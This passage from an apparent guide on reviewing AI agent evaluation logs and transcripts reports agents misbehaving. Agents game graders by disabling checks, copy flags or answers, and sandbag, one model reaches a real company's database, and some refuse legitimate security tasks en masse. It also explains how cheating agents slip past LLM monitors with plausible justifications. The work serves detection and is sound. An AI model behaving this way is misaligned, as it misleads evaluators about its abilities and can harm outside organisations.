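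Logs can also be dangerous to the people who use them. AISI's *Log Files* warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. Ordinary viewing does not run code named in the log, but using the log to retry an evaluation does. Evaluators should therefore retry an evaluation from a partner's log only if they trust the source.

### How long to keep logs

Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August. If it had deleted its logs after six months, it could not have found the incident. Keeping logs for at least a year seems sensible for agents with any route to real systems, and infrastructure logs should be kept as long as the transcripts they help explain.

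Log size is less of an obstacle if repeated messages are stored only once. Each model call normally repeats the whole conversation so far, so a log that saves every call in full grows with the square of the number of turns. If every turn adds 500 tokens, a run of 1,000 turns ends with a conversation of 500,000 tokens, but the inputs to its 1,000 calls total about 250 million. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the result. AISI reports that logs of typical agent benchmarks became about ten times smaller, with greater savings on longer tasks.

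Evaluators should check what their software deletes automatically. When Inspect retries a run after an error, its record of the failed attempt starts at the last model call. An agent could do something harmful, crash an hour later and succeed on the second attempt, leaving a finished log with no trace of the harm. Inspect also has an option that deletes interrupted logs after retries. Evaluators should save failed attempts in full, because the agent's actions may have caused the crash.

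### Redacting secrets and personal data

A detailed log can contain passwords, personal data and, after an incident, material taken from an outside organisation. When Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database, for example, any rows it printed would have been in the transcript.

Chan suggests that recording only which tool an agent used, without the inputs and outputs, may sometimes be enough to protect privacy. For evaluations this leaves out too much, because a shell command that lists files would look the same as one that deletes them. Kirgis and colleagues instead recommend combining anonymisation with restricted access for independent evaluators.

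Evaluators can keep a sealed original log for investigations and give most reviewers a redacted copy. They should replace each secret with a consistent label, such as "key A", so reviewers can still see that the agent found a key in one file and used it elsewhere. Automated redaction works well for keys with a fixed format but can miss a password in ordinary prose, so somebody should check a sample before the logs leave the organisation. Some secrets are better kept out of the logs altogether. Inspect, for instance, does not store the addresses it uses to notify human operators.

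### Inspect's log format

Inspect writes one log for each task it evaluates. The default file type, `.eval`, is about an eighth the size of plain text, and a program can read one run from it without loading the rest. In Inspect, a sample is one task instance and an epoch is one attempt at it, so one run is one epoch of one sample.

According to AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the top of the log file describes the set-up, including the model, sandbox settings, package versions, limits on time and tokens, and any policy for approving tool calls. It also gives the exact version of the evaluator's code and whether that code had unsaved changes. If somebody changes a setting during the evaluation, Inspect records who did it, when and why. The runs follow, each with a unique identifier, its messages, events, scores and times, and the limit that stopped it, if any.

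The events make up the detailed record. For the picoCTF challenge with `unpackme.flag.py`, the types in AISI's *inspect_ai.event* would appear roughly as follows:

1. A `SampleInitEvent` contains the challenge and the starting state.
2. A `ModelEvent` contains the messages sent to the model, the tools on offer, the settings and the reply.
3. A `ToolEvent` contains the identifier of the tool call, the command, the result, and the start and finish times.
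4. A `SandboxEvent` contains the command that ran in the container, its exit code and up to 100 lines of output.
5. After more rounds of this kind, a `ScoreEvent` contains the mark and the correct flag.

Inspect can also group events into nested spans, which help a reviewer follow a sub-agent's work. Tool and sandbox events record different aspects of the same action, but the harness produces both, so neither would include a connection that a background script opened later. Reviewers therefore also need infrastructure logs.

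Some default settings record too little for an investigation. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for any that failed, but evaluators can set it to keep them all. It always keeps the identifiers that providers assign to their responses. Evaluators can also add their own entries. AISI's *Log Viewer* gives the example of a search tool that writes a line to the transcript for every web query.

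Reviewers can correct a score or mark a run as invalid, and Inspect keeps the original score and records who made each change and why. This history is useful for honest corrections, but someone who can write to the log file could bypass it, so protection against tampering has to come from the storage.

### Why incompatible formats hinder review

Other developers arrange the same information differently. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, puts the model's reasoning and a security-risk rating in the same event as the action. In Inspect, the reasoning is part of the model's reply, and the action has its own event with no field for a risk rating. NVIDIA records the start and end of each operation as two events with a shared identifier, while Inspect records both times in one event. A program that counts tool calls by counting events would count each call twice in NVIDIA's format.

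These differences mean that a review tool written for one format needs a converter for every other. Transluce provides one that converts Inspect logs to the format of Docent, its analysis tool. Converters take time to write and maintain, and they can lose distinctions that matter. LatticeFlow, for example, has no specific type for Inspect's sandbox and approval events and puts them in a general "custom" category. An automated search for approval events would then find none, and a reviewer might conclude that no tool calls had been rejected.

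A simpler shared format can also discard too much. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reduces each step to a role, such as user or tool, and its text. This lets people apply one labelling procedure to many benchmarks, but those two fields are not enough to match a tool call to a network connection.

Language models can do some of the conversion. Wang and colleagues describe a prototype that handles changing formats better than fixed rules do, but its success rate can fall as events become more varied. They also warn that records with the same structure may differ in meaning. For example, Kapoor and colleagues found that providers count tokens differently.

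Shared standards would reduce this work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that companies are starting to adopt common naming rules for agent records from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Kirgis and colleagues want formats to work together, though they see some benefit in variety while the tools are still developing. In the meantime, evaluators should keep the original file with every converted copy and compare the number of tool calls, errors and approvals in both before anyone reviews them.

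## Reviewing transcripts by hand

People need to read transcripts before they can write sensible criteria for labelling them, or judge whether software applies those criteria correctly. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, warn that evaluators are often tempted to rush this reading or skip it. Their guide, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, brings together current practice.

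### The procedure

Reviewers first choose which transcripts to read, either at random or because something about a run looks odd. For a first look, Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing runs of different lengths and from every score category. Reviewers should read some transcripts in full, but can get through more by reading only the start and end of others.

The reader needs the task rules, the list of tools, the grader's decision and the intended solution alongside the transcript. In one run from MALT, METR's (2025) collection of labelled transcripts, the agent had to make a model-training script run faster. It skipped the training and put a link to the existing reference model where the newly trained one belonged. Creating a link is an ordinary command, so only a reader who knows that the script still had to train a model would recognise the shortcut.

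The reviewer marks each step where something notable happens and writes down what the agent did there. Reading about five turns before and after that step can be more useful than reading the whole transcript. Some events need more than one mark. For example, GPT-5 took a Cybench flag from a published walkthrough. A reviewer would mark both the step where it downloaded the walkthrough and the step where it submitted the flag, because an agent can open a forbidden source without using it. CAISI found such a case on SWE-bench Verified, where Opus 4 looked at later changes to a project's code but never at the fix for its own task.

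The reader then labels the run against written criteria. Kirgis and colleagues describe writing these criteria as a funnel, in which the evaluator starts with a general question, reads examples, and narrows the question to a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Dubois and colleagues did this for refusals. They began with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They then found agents that dropped a task by claiming it was unsolvable, and added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal.

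The criteria must also specify whether failed attempts count. METR labels a run as positive if the agent attempted the behaviour, even if it failed, while CAISI's published cheating rates include only successful attempts, so their results are not directly comparable.

One careful reader is enough for a factual label, such as whether a tool call succeeded. For a label that requires judgement, several people should label the same transcripts without seeing each other's answers, any automated result, or what the researcher hopes to find. They should also read the transcripts in random order, because a transcript's position can affect its label.

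Percentage agreement is misleading when bad runs are rare. Suppose two people label the same 200 transcripts. Both flag the same four, and each flags four more that the other accepts. They agree on 96% of the transcripts but on only 4 of the 12 that either of them flagged. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the measures that Dubois and colleagues recommend, corrects for agreement by chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example it is about 0.48.

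Readers can settle disagreements by majority vote, or discuss them and vote again. They should also ask why they disagreed, since the cause is often an ambiguous category. If they change the criteria, they need to relabel the earlier transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues advise testing the final criteria on transcripts that were not used to write them.

### AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI combined reading transcripts by hand with automated checks in a study of its private security tests. Nine models each made ten attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two developers and were publicly released between February 2024 and May 2025. AISI anonymised them as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, numbered from oldest to newest. Each agent could use up to 2.5 million tokens and submit any number of flags. If the model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold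 prompted it to continue.

In a small manual review, staff read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks, looking for bugs and for signs that an agent had not shown its full ability. They saw B4 and B5 refuse tasks outright. A1, B2 and B3 made an initial attempt but then often gave up, asked the user for help or gave the user instructions. A4 kept switching between approaches, B1 repeated the same tool calls, and B2 and B3 became wordy and incoherent.

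AISI then used software to measure how common these patterns were. It counted messages and tool calls in all 6,390 transcripts and ran phrase searches and language-model scans on a subset. In the scans, GPT-4.1 read the agent's messages one at a time and checked each for a given statement, such as a claim that the task was impossible.

| Pattern | Models | How AISI measured it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
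| Outright refusal | B4 | Message counts and phrase search | About 30% of runs |
| Outright refusal | B5 | Phrase search | 10% of runs |
| Warning that the run broke the developer's usage policy | B5 | Phrase search | 31% of runs |
| Replies that included a tool call | B1, B2, B3 | Message counts | Below 75% of replies |
| Giving up, or turning to the user | B1, B2, B3 | Language-model scan | 20–60% of messages |

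UK AISI's shorter summary, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, attributes the 10% refusal rate and the policy warnings to two different agents, but the full study attributes both to B5. The summary also reports that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their replies. AISI found almost no broken tool calls in the error log, so they do not explain the low rates.

B4's refusals distorted the results the most. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In the scores, these runs looked like failures to solve the task. AISI concluded that it could not judge B4's ability on tasks that the model had not tried.

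During the manual review, a reader also noticed that A3 and A4 hardly used reasoning, even though AISI had set it to "high" for both models. Token counts confirmed this.

The study is better evidence that these faults occur than of their exact rates. AISI only spot-checked the scans, and it acknowledged that its manual review lacked a tight protocol for recording what readers found and a sampling method that could bound how common each fault was. The models are also old, and the newest two, A4 and B5, rarely triggered any of the scans. Scanning ten failed transcripts from each model cost about £300, or a little over £3 per transcript.

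AISI staff read only failed runs, so they could not have noticed an agent that passed by cheating. They did check for runs that ended after a single message from the agent, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none. However, an agent that needed 20 messages to find a published answer would have passed that check.

### METR's 2024 protocol and why successful runs matter

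Evaluators have long focused on failures. In March 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out dangerous tasks on its own. Under the protocol, a reviewer would read every run that scored below the maximum, find out why the agent had failed, and rule out problems with the task, grader, infrastructure or scaffold.

In the accompanying guidelines, METR (2024) asked evaluators to write down the reason for each failure and sort it into one of three groups:

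- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works for almost any task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. If they remain after a good-faith effort to improve the agent, they stand.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that could cause problems on other tasks. For example, an agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

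An outside reviewer could then compare these explanations with the transcripts. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

The protocol's emphasis on failures suited METR's aim of not underestimating a dangerous model, because an ability hidden by a bug shows up as a failed run. The protocol also told evaluators to treat scores as a warning sign if they were far above those on similar tasks or varied wildly between attempts. But an agent that cheats on a task of ordinary difficulty can get a score that looks normal.

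Cheating can inflate a pass rate only through runs that pass. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a check in the software was failing because of overlapping data. o4-mini disabled the check instead of removing the overlap, and the grader accepted the result. A review of failed runs would have missed this case and mostly turned up unsuccessful cheating, which CAISI found to be much more common than successful cheating. On Cybench, for example, every model guessed at a flag in at least one task, but no guess was correct.

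Evaluators should therefore read both passing and failing runs and count each behaviour separately in the two groups, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend. If almost all the cheating is in failed runs, it has hardly inflated the score, but it may still reveal something about how the agent behaves. UK AISI has widened its practice since the 6,390-transcript study, and its staff now review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes to make sure cheating has not inflated the result, according to its July 2026 publication *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI says this extra work delays results.

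### What people do well

People can notice things that nobody told them to look for. One of A1's messages in the AISI study began "My dearest friend" and lamented the agent's failure at length. Nobody would have thought to search for this, but after a reader noticed the style, a scan found emotional or idiomatic language in about 30% of A1's messages. The style hardly matters, but AISI found the refusals the same way, by reading first and counting afterwards.

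A close reader may also spot a flaw in the environment. Dubois and colleagues give the example of AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages included a folder path containing the word "benchmark", from which the agent could infer that it was in a test. Researchers discovered this only later.

People can also use context that a simple rule would miss. Some agents on CVE-Bench removed the protections from the source code of the software they were attacking. CAISI had given them that copy to experiment on, and the real target was running on another machine. A reader who knows this can see that the edit had no effect on the score, even though it looks like tampering with the test.

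Reading transcripts is especially useful for finding broken tasks. In the τ-Bench review described earlier, Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and that more capable agents failed relatively more often. They used language models to flag answers the benchmark might have graded wrongly, then checked every task by hand. Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. They later learned that another group had already found many of the same problems, which makes the diagnosis more credible.

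### Where human review fails

The biggest obstacle is volume. Many of AISI's transcripts contained more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one transcript of that length takes 40 minutes to read, and 6,390 of them would take one person about two years working full-time. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI called manual review of every transcript in its own archive infeasible.

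Readers also get tired. Dubois and colleagues suggest using several people even for factual labels, to catch lapses of attention, but give no figure for how often these occur. An evaluator can measure this by adding transcripts with known problems to the set and counting how many each reader finds.

Some problems take specialist knowledge to recognise. METR's guidelines assume that an attentive reader without subject expertise can spot the common spurious failures, such as an agent waiting for permission that nobody will give. Deciding whether an agent exploited the intended software flaw or a different one is much harder, and a general reader may accept the agent's account. Experts cost more, so it makes sense for general readers to pass them only the difficult cases.

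Experts can disagree about what an agent was attempting, and METR acknowledges that some of its MALT labels are open to interpretation. Other behaviour may leave no visible trace. For example, an agent that deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging) could look exactly like a weaker model. METR searched its existing runs for sandbagging and found none, but it warns that detecting it may require comparing results across many tasks.

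### How many transcripts to read

Suppose a share *p* of all runs is bad and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random. Each transcript has a probability of 1 − *p* of being acceptable, so the chance that the reviewer sees no bad run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer needs this to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When *p* is small, the answer is close to 3/*p*. The table uses three of CAISI's cheating rates, which are lower bounds, and assumes 40 minutes per transcript.

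| Share of bad runs | Transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | About 61 | 41 hours |
| 0.3% | About 997 | 665 hours |
| 0.1% | About 2,995 | 1,997 hours |

One person could read the first sample in about a week, but the last would take a year. The sample sizes in the table are also large enough only if the reviewer recognises every bad run. If the reviewer misses one in five, the effective rate falls to 0.8*p*, and the first sample grows from 61 transcripts to 77.

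Reviewers can read far fewer transcripts if they only want to know whether cheating inflated the score. CAISI's rates count only successful cheating, so reviewers can leave out the failed runs. If half of all runs pass, a rate of 0.3% among all runs becomes 0.6% among passing runs, and the required sample shrinks to about 498.

By the same formula, if a reviewer reads 100 random transcripts and finds nothing, the true rate could still be nearly 3%.

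The formula treats each draw as independent, as if the reviewer could draw the same run twice. It needs a correction when bad runs are so rare that the reviewer has to read a large share of the transcripts. In Anthropic's first review, 6 of 141,006 runs were bad. A reviewer who reads a fraction *f* of the runs without repeats has a probability of about (1 − *f*)⁶ of missing all six. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer must read about 39% of the runs, or roughly 55,400. At 40 minutes each, that would take more than 18 years of full-time work.

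A reviewer who found one bad run would still have missed two of the three incidents. Four of the six bad runs affected the same organisation, and the other two incidents happened in one run each. To have a 95% chance of finding all three, a reviewer would need to read about 97.5% of the runs. Reading runs at random can detect a common fault in an evaluation, but it is practically useless for finding rare and serious events.

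### Random and targeted samples

Reviewers can do much better by starting with runs that look unusual. Surprising scores are worth checking for cheating and broken tasks. Dubois and colleagues suggest checking successes that took suspiciously few steps, and agents that solved hard tasks while failing easy ones. Long runs are more likely to reveal refusals, loops and faulty tools, as B4's 800-message transcripts did. They are a poor place to look for quick cheats, since transcripts with fewer than 100 messages were mostly successes in AISI's study.

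Unusual network use is the best of these signs for detecting harm to outsiders. A connection to an unapproved address is suspicious whatever the run's score or length. But reviewers need good infrastructure logs to spot it, and they can't use it to catch an agent that found the answer in a local file.

Suppose 30 of 10,000 runs are bad, and a network rule flags 200 runs, including 20 of the bad ones. Someone who reads those 200 transcripts can find all 20, while 200 transcripts chosen at random from all the runs would include fewer than one bad run on average. The other 10 bad runs are among the 9,800 that the rule didn't flag, and a random sample of 200 of those would have only about a 19% chance of including any of them.

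A targeted sample also cannot show how common a behaviour is. In this example, 10% of the selected runs are bad, compared with 0.3% of all runs. METR gives the same warning about MALT, where it found cheating by looking for odd scores and keywords such as "hack" and "exploit", and by using some automated classification. The collection contains 103 unprompted examples of agents bypassing or ignoring a task's constraints, but that number depends on where METR looked.

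METR's searches probably missed a lot. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless but did not review by hand, and METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. That would be about 490 runs, whereas METR had identified fewer than 200 unprompted examples of any kind. Some of the 490 may involve only minor behaviour, but they are a good reason to read some runs that no search flagged.

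Evaluators should therefore draw both kinds of sample and keep the results separate. They can use the targeted sample to find as many problems as possible and the random one to estimate how common those problems are. It also helps to include a few runs of every task in the random sample, because loopholes tend to be concentrated in certain tasks. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few tasks, so reviewing a few transcripts from each task could expose a loophole sooner than reviewing the same total number drawn from all tasks combined.

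Both kinds of sample depend on a complete list of runs. The runs that Anthropic collected for its July review did not include the January incident, so someone who read all 141,006 transcripts would still have missed it.

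## Building and testing automated reviewers

Software can check every run in an archive, but someone has to decide what it should flag. A monitor is any automated check that flags activity. Evaluators use three main types: fixed rules, statistical alerts and LLM reviewers, which are language models that read transcripts and apply written criteria.

### What each type of monitor can detect

A fixed rule flags an exact event, such as a connection to a blocked domain, an edit to a test file, or the error message "command not found". Rules take little compute, produce the same result every time, and work on both infrastructure logs and transcripts.

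Rules work less well for behaviour that can take many forms. Dubois and colleagues tried to find refusals in security tests by searching the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but a manual check found clear refusals it had missed because they used other words. The wording also varied between generations of models.

A rule can also detect an event correctly without showing whether it mattered. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the test files, o4-mini most often. A rule would catch these edits, but they did not affect the score because the harness restores the tests before grading. o4-mini passed five tasks by cheating, and in those it changed the software itself, by removing checks or adding special treatment for the tested cases. CAISI found these five solutions with LLM reviewers.

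Statistical alerts flag runs or tasks with unusual numbers, such as a very high token count or scores that vary widely between attempts. They can expose faults that nobody anticipated, but they can't identify the cause, and they miss cheating that produces ordinary numbers.

Checking whether repeated runs agree with one another can miss a discrepancy with the recorded score. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 professional tasks five times with each of five agents. They called a task unstable if its repeats fell into different score bands (pass, partial or fail). Gemini 3.6 Flash had a perfect recorded score on one task but scored zero in all five repeats. The check classified this task as stable because it compared the repeats only with one another.

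LLM reviewers can judge behaviour that depends on context, such as a refusal phrased in an unfamiliar way or a solution that differs from the intended one, but they make mistakes and may give different answers when run twice on the same transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend running several types of monitor on the same transcripts and reading the cases where they disagree.

### Tracing where an answer came from

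Some cheating involves no suspicious command or message. An agent can write down a number it never calculated, and the grader will accept it if it is right. Sediqin and colleagues combined fixed rules with an LLM reviewer to look for such answers:

1. The software uses the reference answer, which the agent never saw, to pick out the answer values in the agent's output.
2. It searches for each value in the output of commands the agent executed, in the prompt and the files the agent read, and in text the agent typed.
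3. It labels a value "derived" if it appears in executed output, "given" if it came from the prompt or an input file, "typed" if the agent wrote it by hand, and "ungrounded" if it appears nowhere.
4. It searches the agent's messages for admissions of copying or inventing values. An admission alone does not count against the run.
5. GPT-5.5 reviews any values that remain unclear, along with the task and the agent's code. It votes three times, and at least two votes must go against the agent. It clears the value if the task allowed a direct answer.

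In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for a value it was supposed to compute. Re-running the grader produced the same score, but the trace showed that the value had been in the prompt.

Sediqin and colleagues applied the check to 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The check flagged 10.3% of the runs by Claude Opus 5 and 50.5% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, with the other three agents in between. The researchers examined all 49 flagged runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and all 14 by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and agreed with every flag.

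They also tested whether the check missed cases by inserting the correct answer into runs it had cleared. The check caught 36 of 38 cases in which the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 in which executed code had written the value. A script that prints an invented number can make it look calculated. The check therefore gives good evidence against the runs it flags, but little assurance about the rest. It is also less useful when the answer is a program, as in many tasks on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

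The LLM reviewer decided most of the flags, between 78% and 100% for each agent. Across a larger set of four checks, however, Sediqin and colleagues report that most of the passes they rejected needed no model judgement. Of 84 recorded passes, 65 failed at least one check, and 50 of those failed when the software re-ran the grader or repeated the task. For ten of the 50, the grader could not run offline, so those passes are unverified but not disproved.

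### Building an LLM reviewer

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for analysing logs: evaluators should decide what the analysis has to establish, confirm that the logs contain the necessary information, test the labels against human judgement, and measure how the labels relate to the scores. CAISI's account of its own reviewers adds much of the practical detail. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, evaluators can now do much of the programming with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI developed with Meridian Labs.

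Automated reviewers need a specific question, because a reviewer asked only whether the agent cheated has to apply its own definition of cheating. For SWE-bench Verified, a better question is whether the agent looked up a later version of the code and used it in its fix.

Evaluators also have to choose how much of the transcript the reviewer reads. A reviewer can identify a timeout from a single tool call, but Dubois and colleagues gave their refusal reviewer whole transcripts because some agents refuse at first and comply later. Language models can overlook material in the middle of a long text, so splitting the transcript or leaving out irrelevant messages helps with some questions. Yes-or-no answers may be more reliable than counts, though Dubois and colleagues describe the evidence for this as anecdotal.

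**Automated reviewers should have the rules, the score and the intended solution.** CAISI found that its reviewers struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so it gave them the original score. The reviewers also flagged legitimate solutions as unintended ones, especially in capture-the-flag tasks, where designers hide flags in many different ways. They became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the official solutions. Benchmark developers could make this easier by distributing solutions in a consistent format, but they would need to keep the solutions away from agents and out of training data. CAISI suggests sharing them only on request.

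**A reviewer should flag too much at first, because false alarms are easier to correct than misses.** For example, CAISI's early reviewers flagged any internet search and any success that differed from the official solution. People then read the flagged runs and narrowed the criteria.

CAISI's reviewers performed best when given concrete examples of what counts as cheating and what does not. For SWE-bench Verified, a list might count installing a newer version of the software to read the fix as cheating, but not installing a package that the software needs. CAISI wrote a separate list for each benchmark and added an "other" category for unfamiliar kinds of cheating.

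Criteria can also be written as a decision procedure. To find faulty tasks in τ-Bench, Kirgis and colleagues had the reviewer check whether the run had failed, whether the agent had followed the policy, and whether it had reasonably followed the user's instructions. The reviewer looked for a fault in the task only if all three were true. This made the reviewer less likely to attribute the agent's own mistake to the benchmark.

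Dubois and colleagues found that automated reviewers sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it, so the prompt should explain the grading task and mark where the transcript begins and ends. Reviewers also sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Requiring them to cite the relevant messages reduces this error and lets a person check each flag quickly.

**Combining several reviewers.** CAISI has three models review each transcript. Each gives a confidence from 1 to 10 for any cheating it finds, and CAISI reports the cases with an average of at least 5. For example, confidences of 8, 6 and 1 average 5, so they would count as a detection. CAISI also used disagreements between reviewers to find unclear criteria.

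Combining reviewers helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 20% of bad runs, a majority vote will miss about 10% when their misses are independent, but still 20% when they all miss the same runs.

False alarms can overlap in the same way. In the τ-Bench review, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the same 29 of the 50 tasks, but judging from the counts, the human reviewers considered only 22 or 23 of those faulty. Requiring both models to agree would have raised precision, the share of flags that are correct, to between 76% and 79%, from 66% for GPT-5 alone and 73% for Sonnet 4.5 alone.

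As with manual labelling, people should test the automated reviewer's final criteria on transcripts that nobody used to write them. CAISI stores its human labels for later tests, but any label that has guided a revision is no longer independent evidence.

The test should also measure recall, the share of bad runs that the reviewer flags, so people have to read some unflagged runs. Because a random sample may contain no bad runs, Dubois and colleagues suggest using a broader monitor to find candidates, or creating artificial examples. Recall measured on the monitor's candidates will probably be too high, because they leave out any bad runs the monitor missed.

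Small tests give imprecise results. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 bad runs, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. Evaluators need to repeat the test whenever they change the reviewer's model, because a new model may apply the same criteria differently.

### What CAISI's reviewers found

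Hamin and Edelman divide the cheating that CAISI found into two types. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the answer and that it would not have in a realistic setting. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automated grader without doing what the task was meant to test.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Type | Share of logs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
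| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just for the tested cases | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the specified flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds. People confirmed every success that CAISI reported, which removed false alarms, but the reviewers may have missed others.

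The averages also don't show how models differed. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks. Both cases of looking up later code came from o3. All five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, so its grader-gaming rate was 1%. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models exploited the same ones. The 4.8% therefore depends heavily on a few faulty tasks and is a poor guide to how often agents cheat elsewhere. The models and the number of attempts also differed between benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

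A network rule could have flagged the online lookups, along with many harmless package installations. It would not have detected the disabled checks, because o4-mini didn't need an outside connection to disable them.

### How the Holistic Agent Leaderboard checked its flags

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares agents on nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 to review 2,184 transcripts from four of them in Docent, Transluce's analysis tool. Their criteria covered instruction violations, tool failures, environment faults, self-correction, checking of results and cheating.

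They then checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand for three of the criteria:

| Benchmark | What the reviewer flagged | Runs checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | Breaking an instruction | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing scientific results) | Checking its own work | 31 | 100% |
| τ-Bench (customer service) | Breaking an instruction | 36 | 94% |

The paper's text names SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, in place of τ-Bench.

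The precision is high, but none of these checks covered the cheating criteria. Even the perfect result comes from only 31 runs, so the true precision could still be about 91%. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure recall, because missed cases are much harder to find in long transcripts. For one AssistantBench criterion, they also compared GPT-5's labels with those of Claude Sonnet 4. The two models agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.82, but they could both be wrong.

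A correct label can still lead to a misleading conclusion. On AssistantBench, the reviewer found environment faults in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. This gap is not strong evidence that such faults cause failure, because the criterion required the run to have ended without a final answer, and a successful run could hardly meet that condition. Kirgis and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from such comparisons without an experiment.

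The log review also uncovered an error in a scaffold from τ-Bench's official code. The scaffold shows the agent worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and excluded all the results. The agents had done nothing wrong, so a monitor that checked only their actions would have missed the error. Simply comparing the examples with the test tasks could have caught it before the first run.

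### Why detection rates depend on the task

To measure recall, evaluators need many runs they know are bad. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) produced such a set without labelling each run by hand. It altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For instance, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2, while the altered test required 3. The prompts told agents not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a faulty one, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions.

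Zhong and colleagues then had language models review the passing runs. On tasks from LiveCodeBench, which ask for a single function, the reviewers detected 86–89% of the cheating. On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve changes to a large software project, Claude Sonnet 4 detected only 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 detected 57–65%. Even at 65%, Opus 4 would have missed about 830 of the 2,371 cheating SWE-bench runs.

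The LiveCodeBench reviewer can compare a short program with a precise description. A SWE-bench fix may affect several files, and the description is often an ambiguous bug report. When Zhong and colleagues read the missed runs, they found agents giving plausible reasons for code that contradicted the instructions.

In one such run, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop the web framework Django from using outdated names for two database settings. The altered test required an old name to take priority over its replacement. The agent wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Opus 4 accepted the explanation because the code supported both names, even though giving priority to the old one defeated the purpose of the task.

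The reviewer's prompt included a specific warning that agents might claim backward compatibility and an instruction to answer "cheating" when unsure, so better instructions alone may not solve the problem. But the prompt did not include the official fix, and that kind of information had made CAISI's reviewers much more reliable. Comparing the agent's code with the fix might have exposed the contradiction.

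The experiment measures false alarms only roughly. The reviewers also flagged some runs on unaltered benchmarks, but when Zhong and colleagues read a selection of these, most were real cheating. The share of runs flagged is therefore an upper limit on the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable runs that a monitor wrongly flags. Both reviewers date from 2025. Newer models may detect more, but newer agents may also give more convincing explanations.

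### Does a model judging a model only move the problem?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a language model can be a competent reviewer even if it is unreliable as an agent, because looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They are answering the objection that evaluators who can't trust a score without examining the run have no obvious reason to trust a model's account of that run, and that a second model used to check the first would need checking too. They claim only that log analysis provides valuable evidence at a reasonable cost, not that it solves evaluation.

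Their τ-Bench results partly support this reply. They compared their manual review, which found 25 of 50 tasks faulty, with two LLM reviewers and a human review by Amazon.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's human reviewers | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The models missed fewer faulty tasks than Amazon's reviewers but raised more false alarms. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, while Amazon's reviewers flagged four. That is acceptable if people check every flag. The comparison may favor the models because Kirgis and colleagues used an initial set of LLM flags in their own manual review, which could have brought their answers closer to the models'. The models were also looking for faulty tasks, which made up half the benchmark. Cheating is usually much rarer, so the same false-positive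 rate would produce many more false alarms for each real case.

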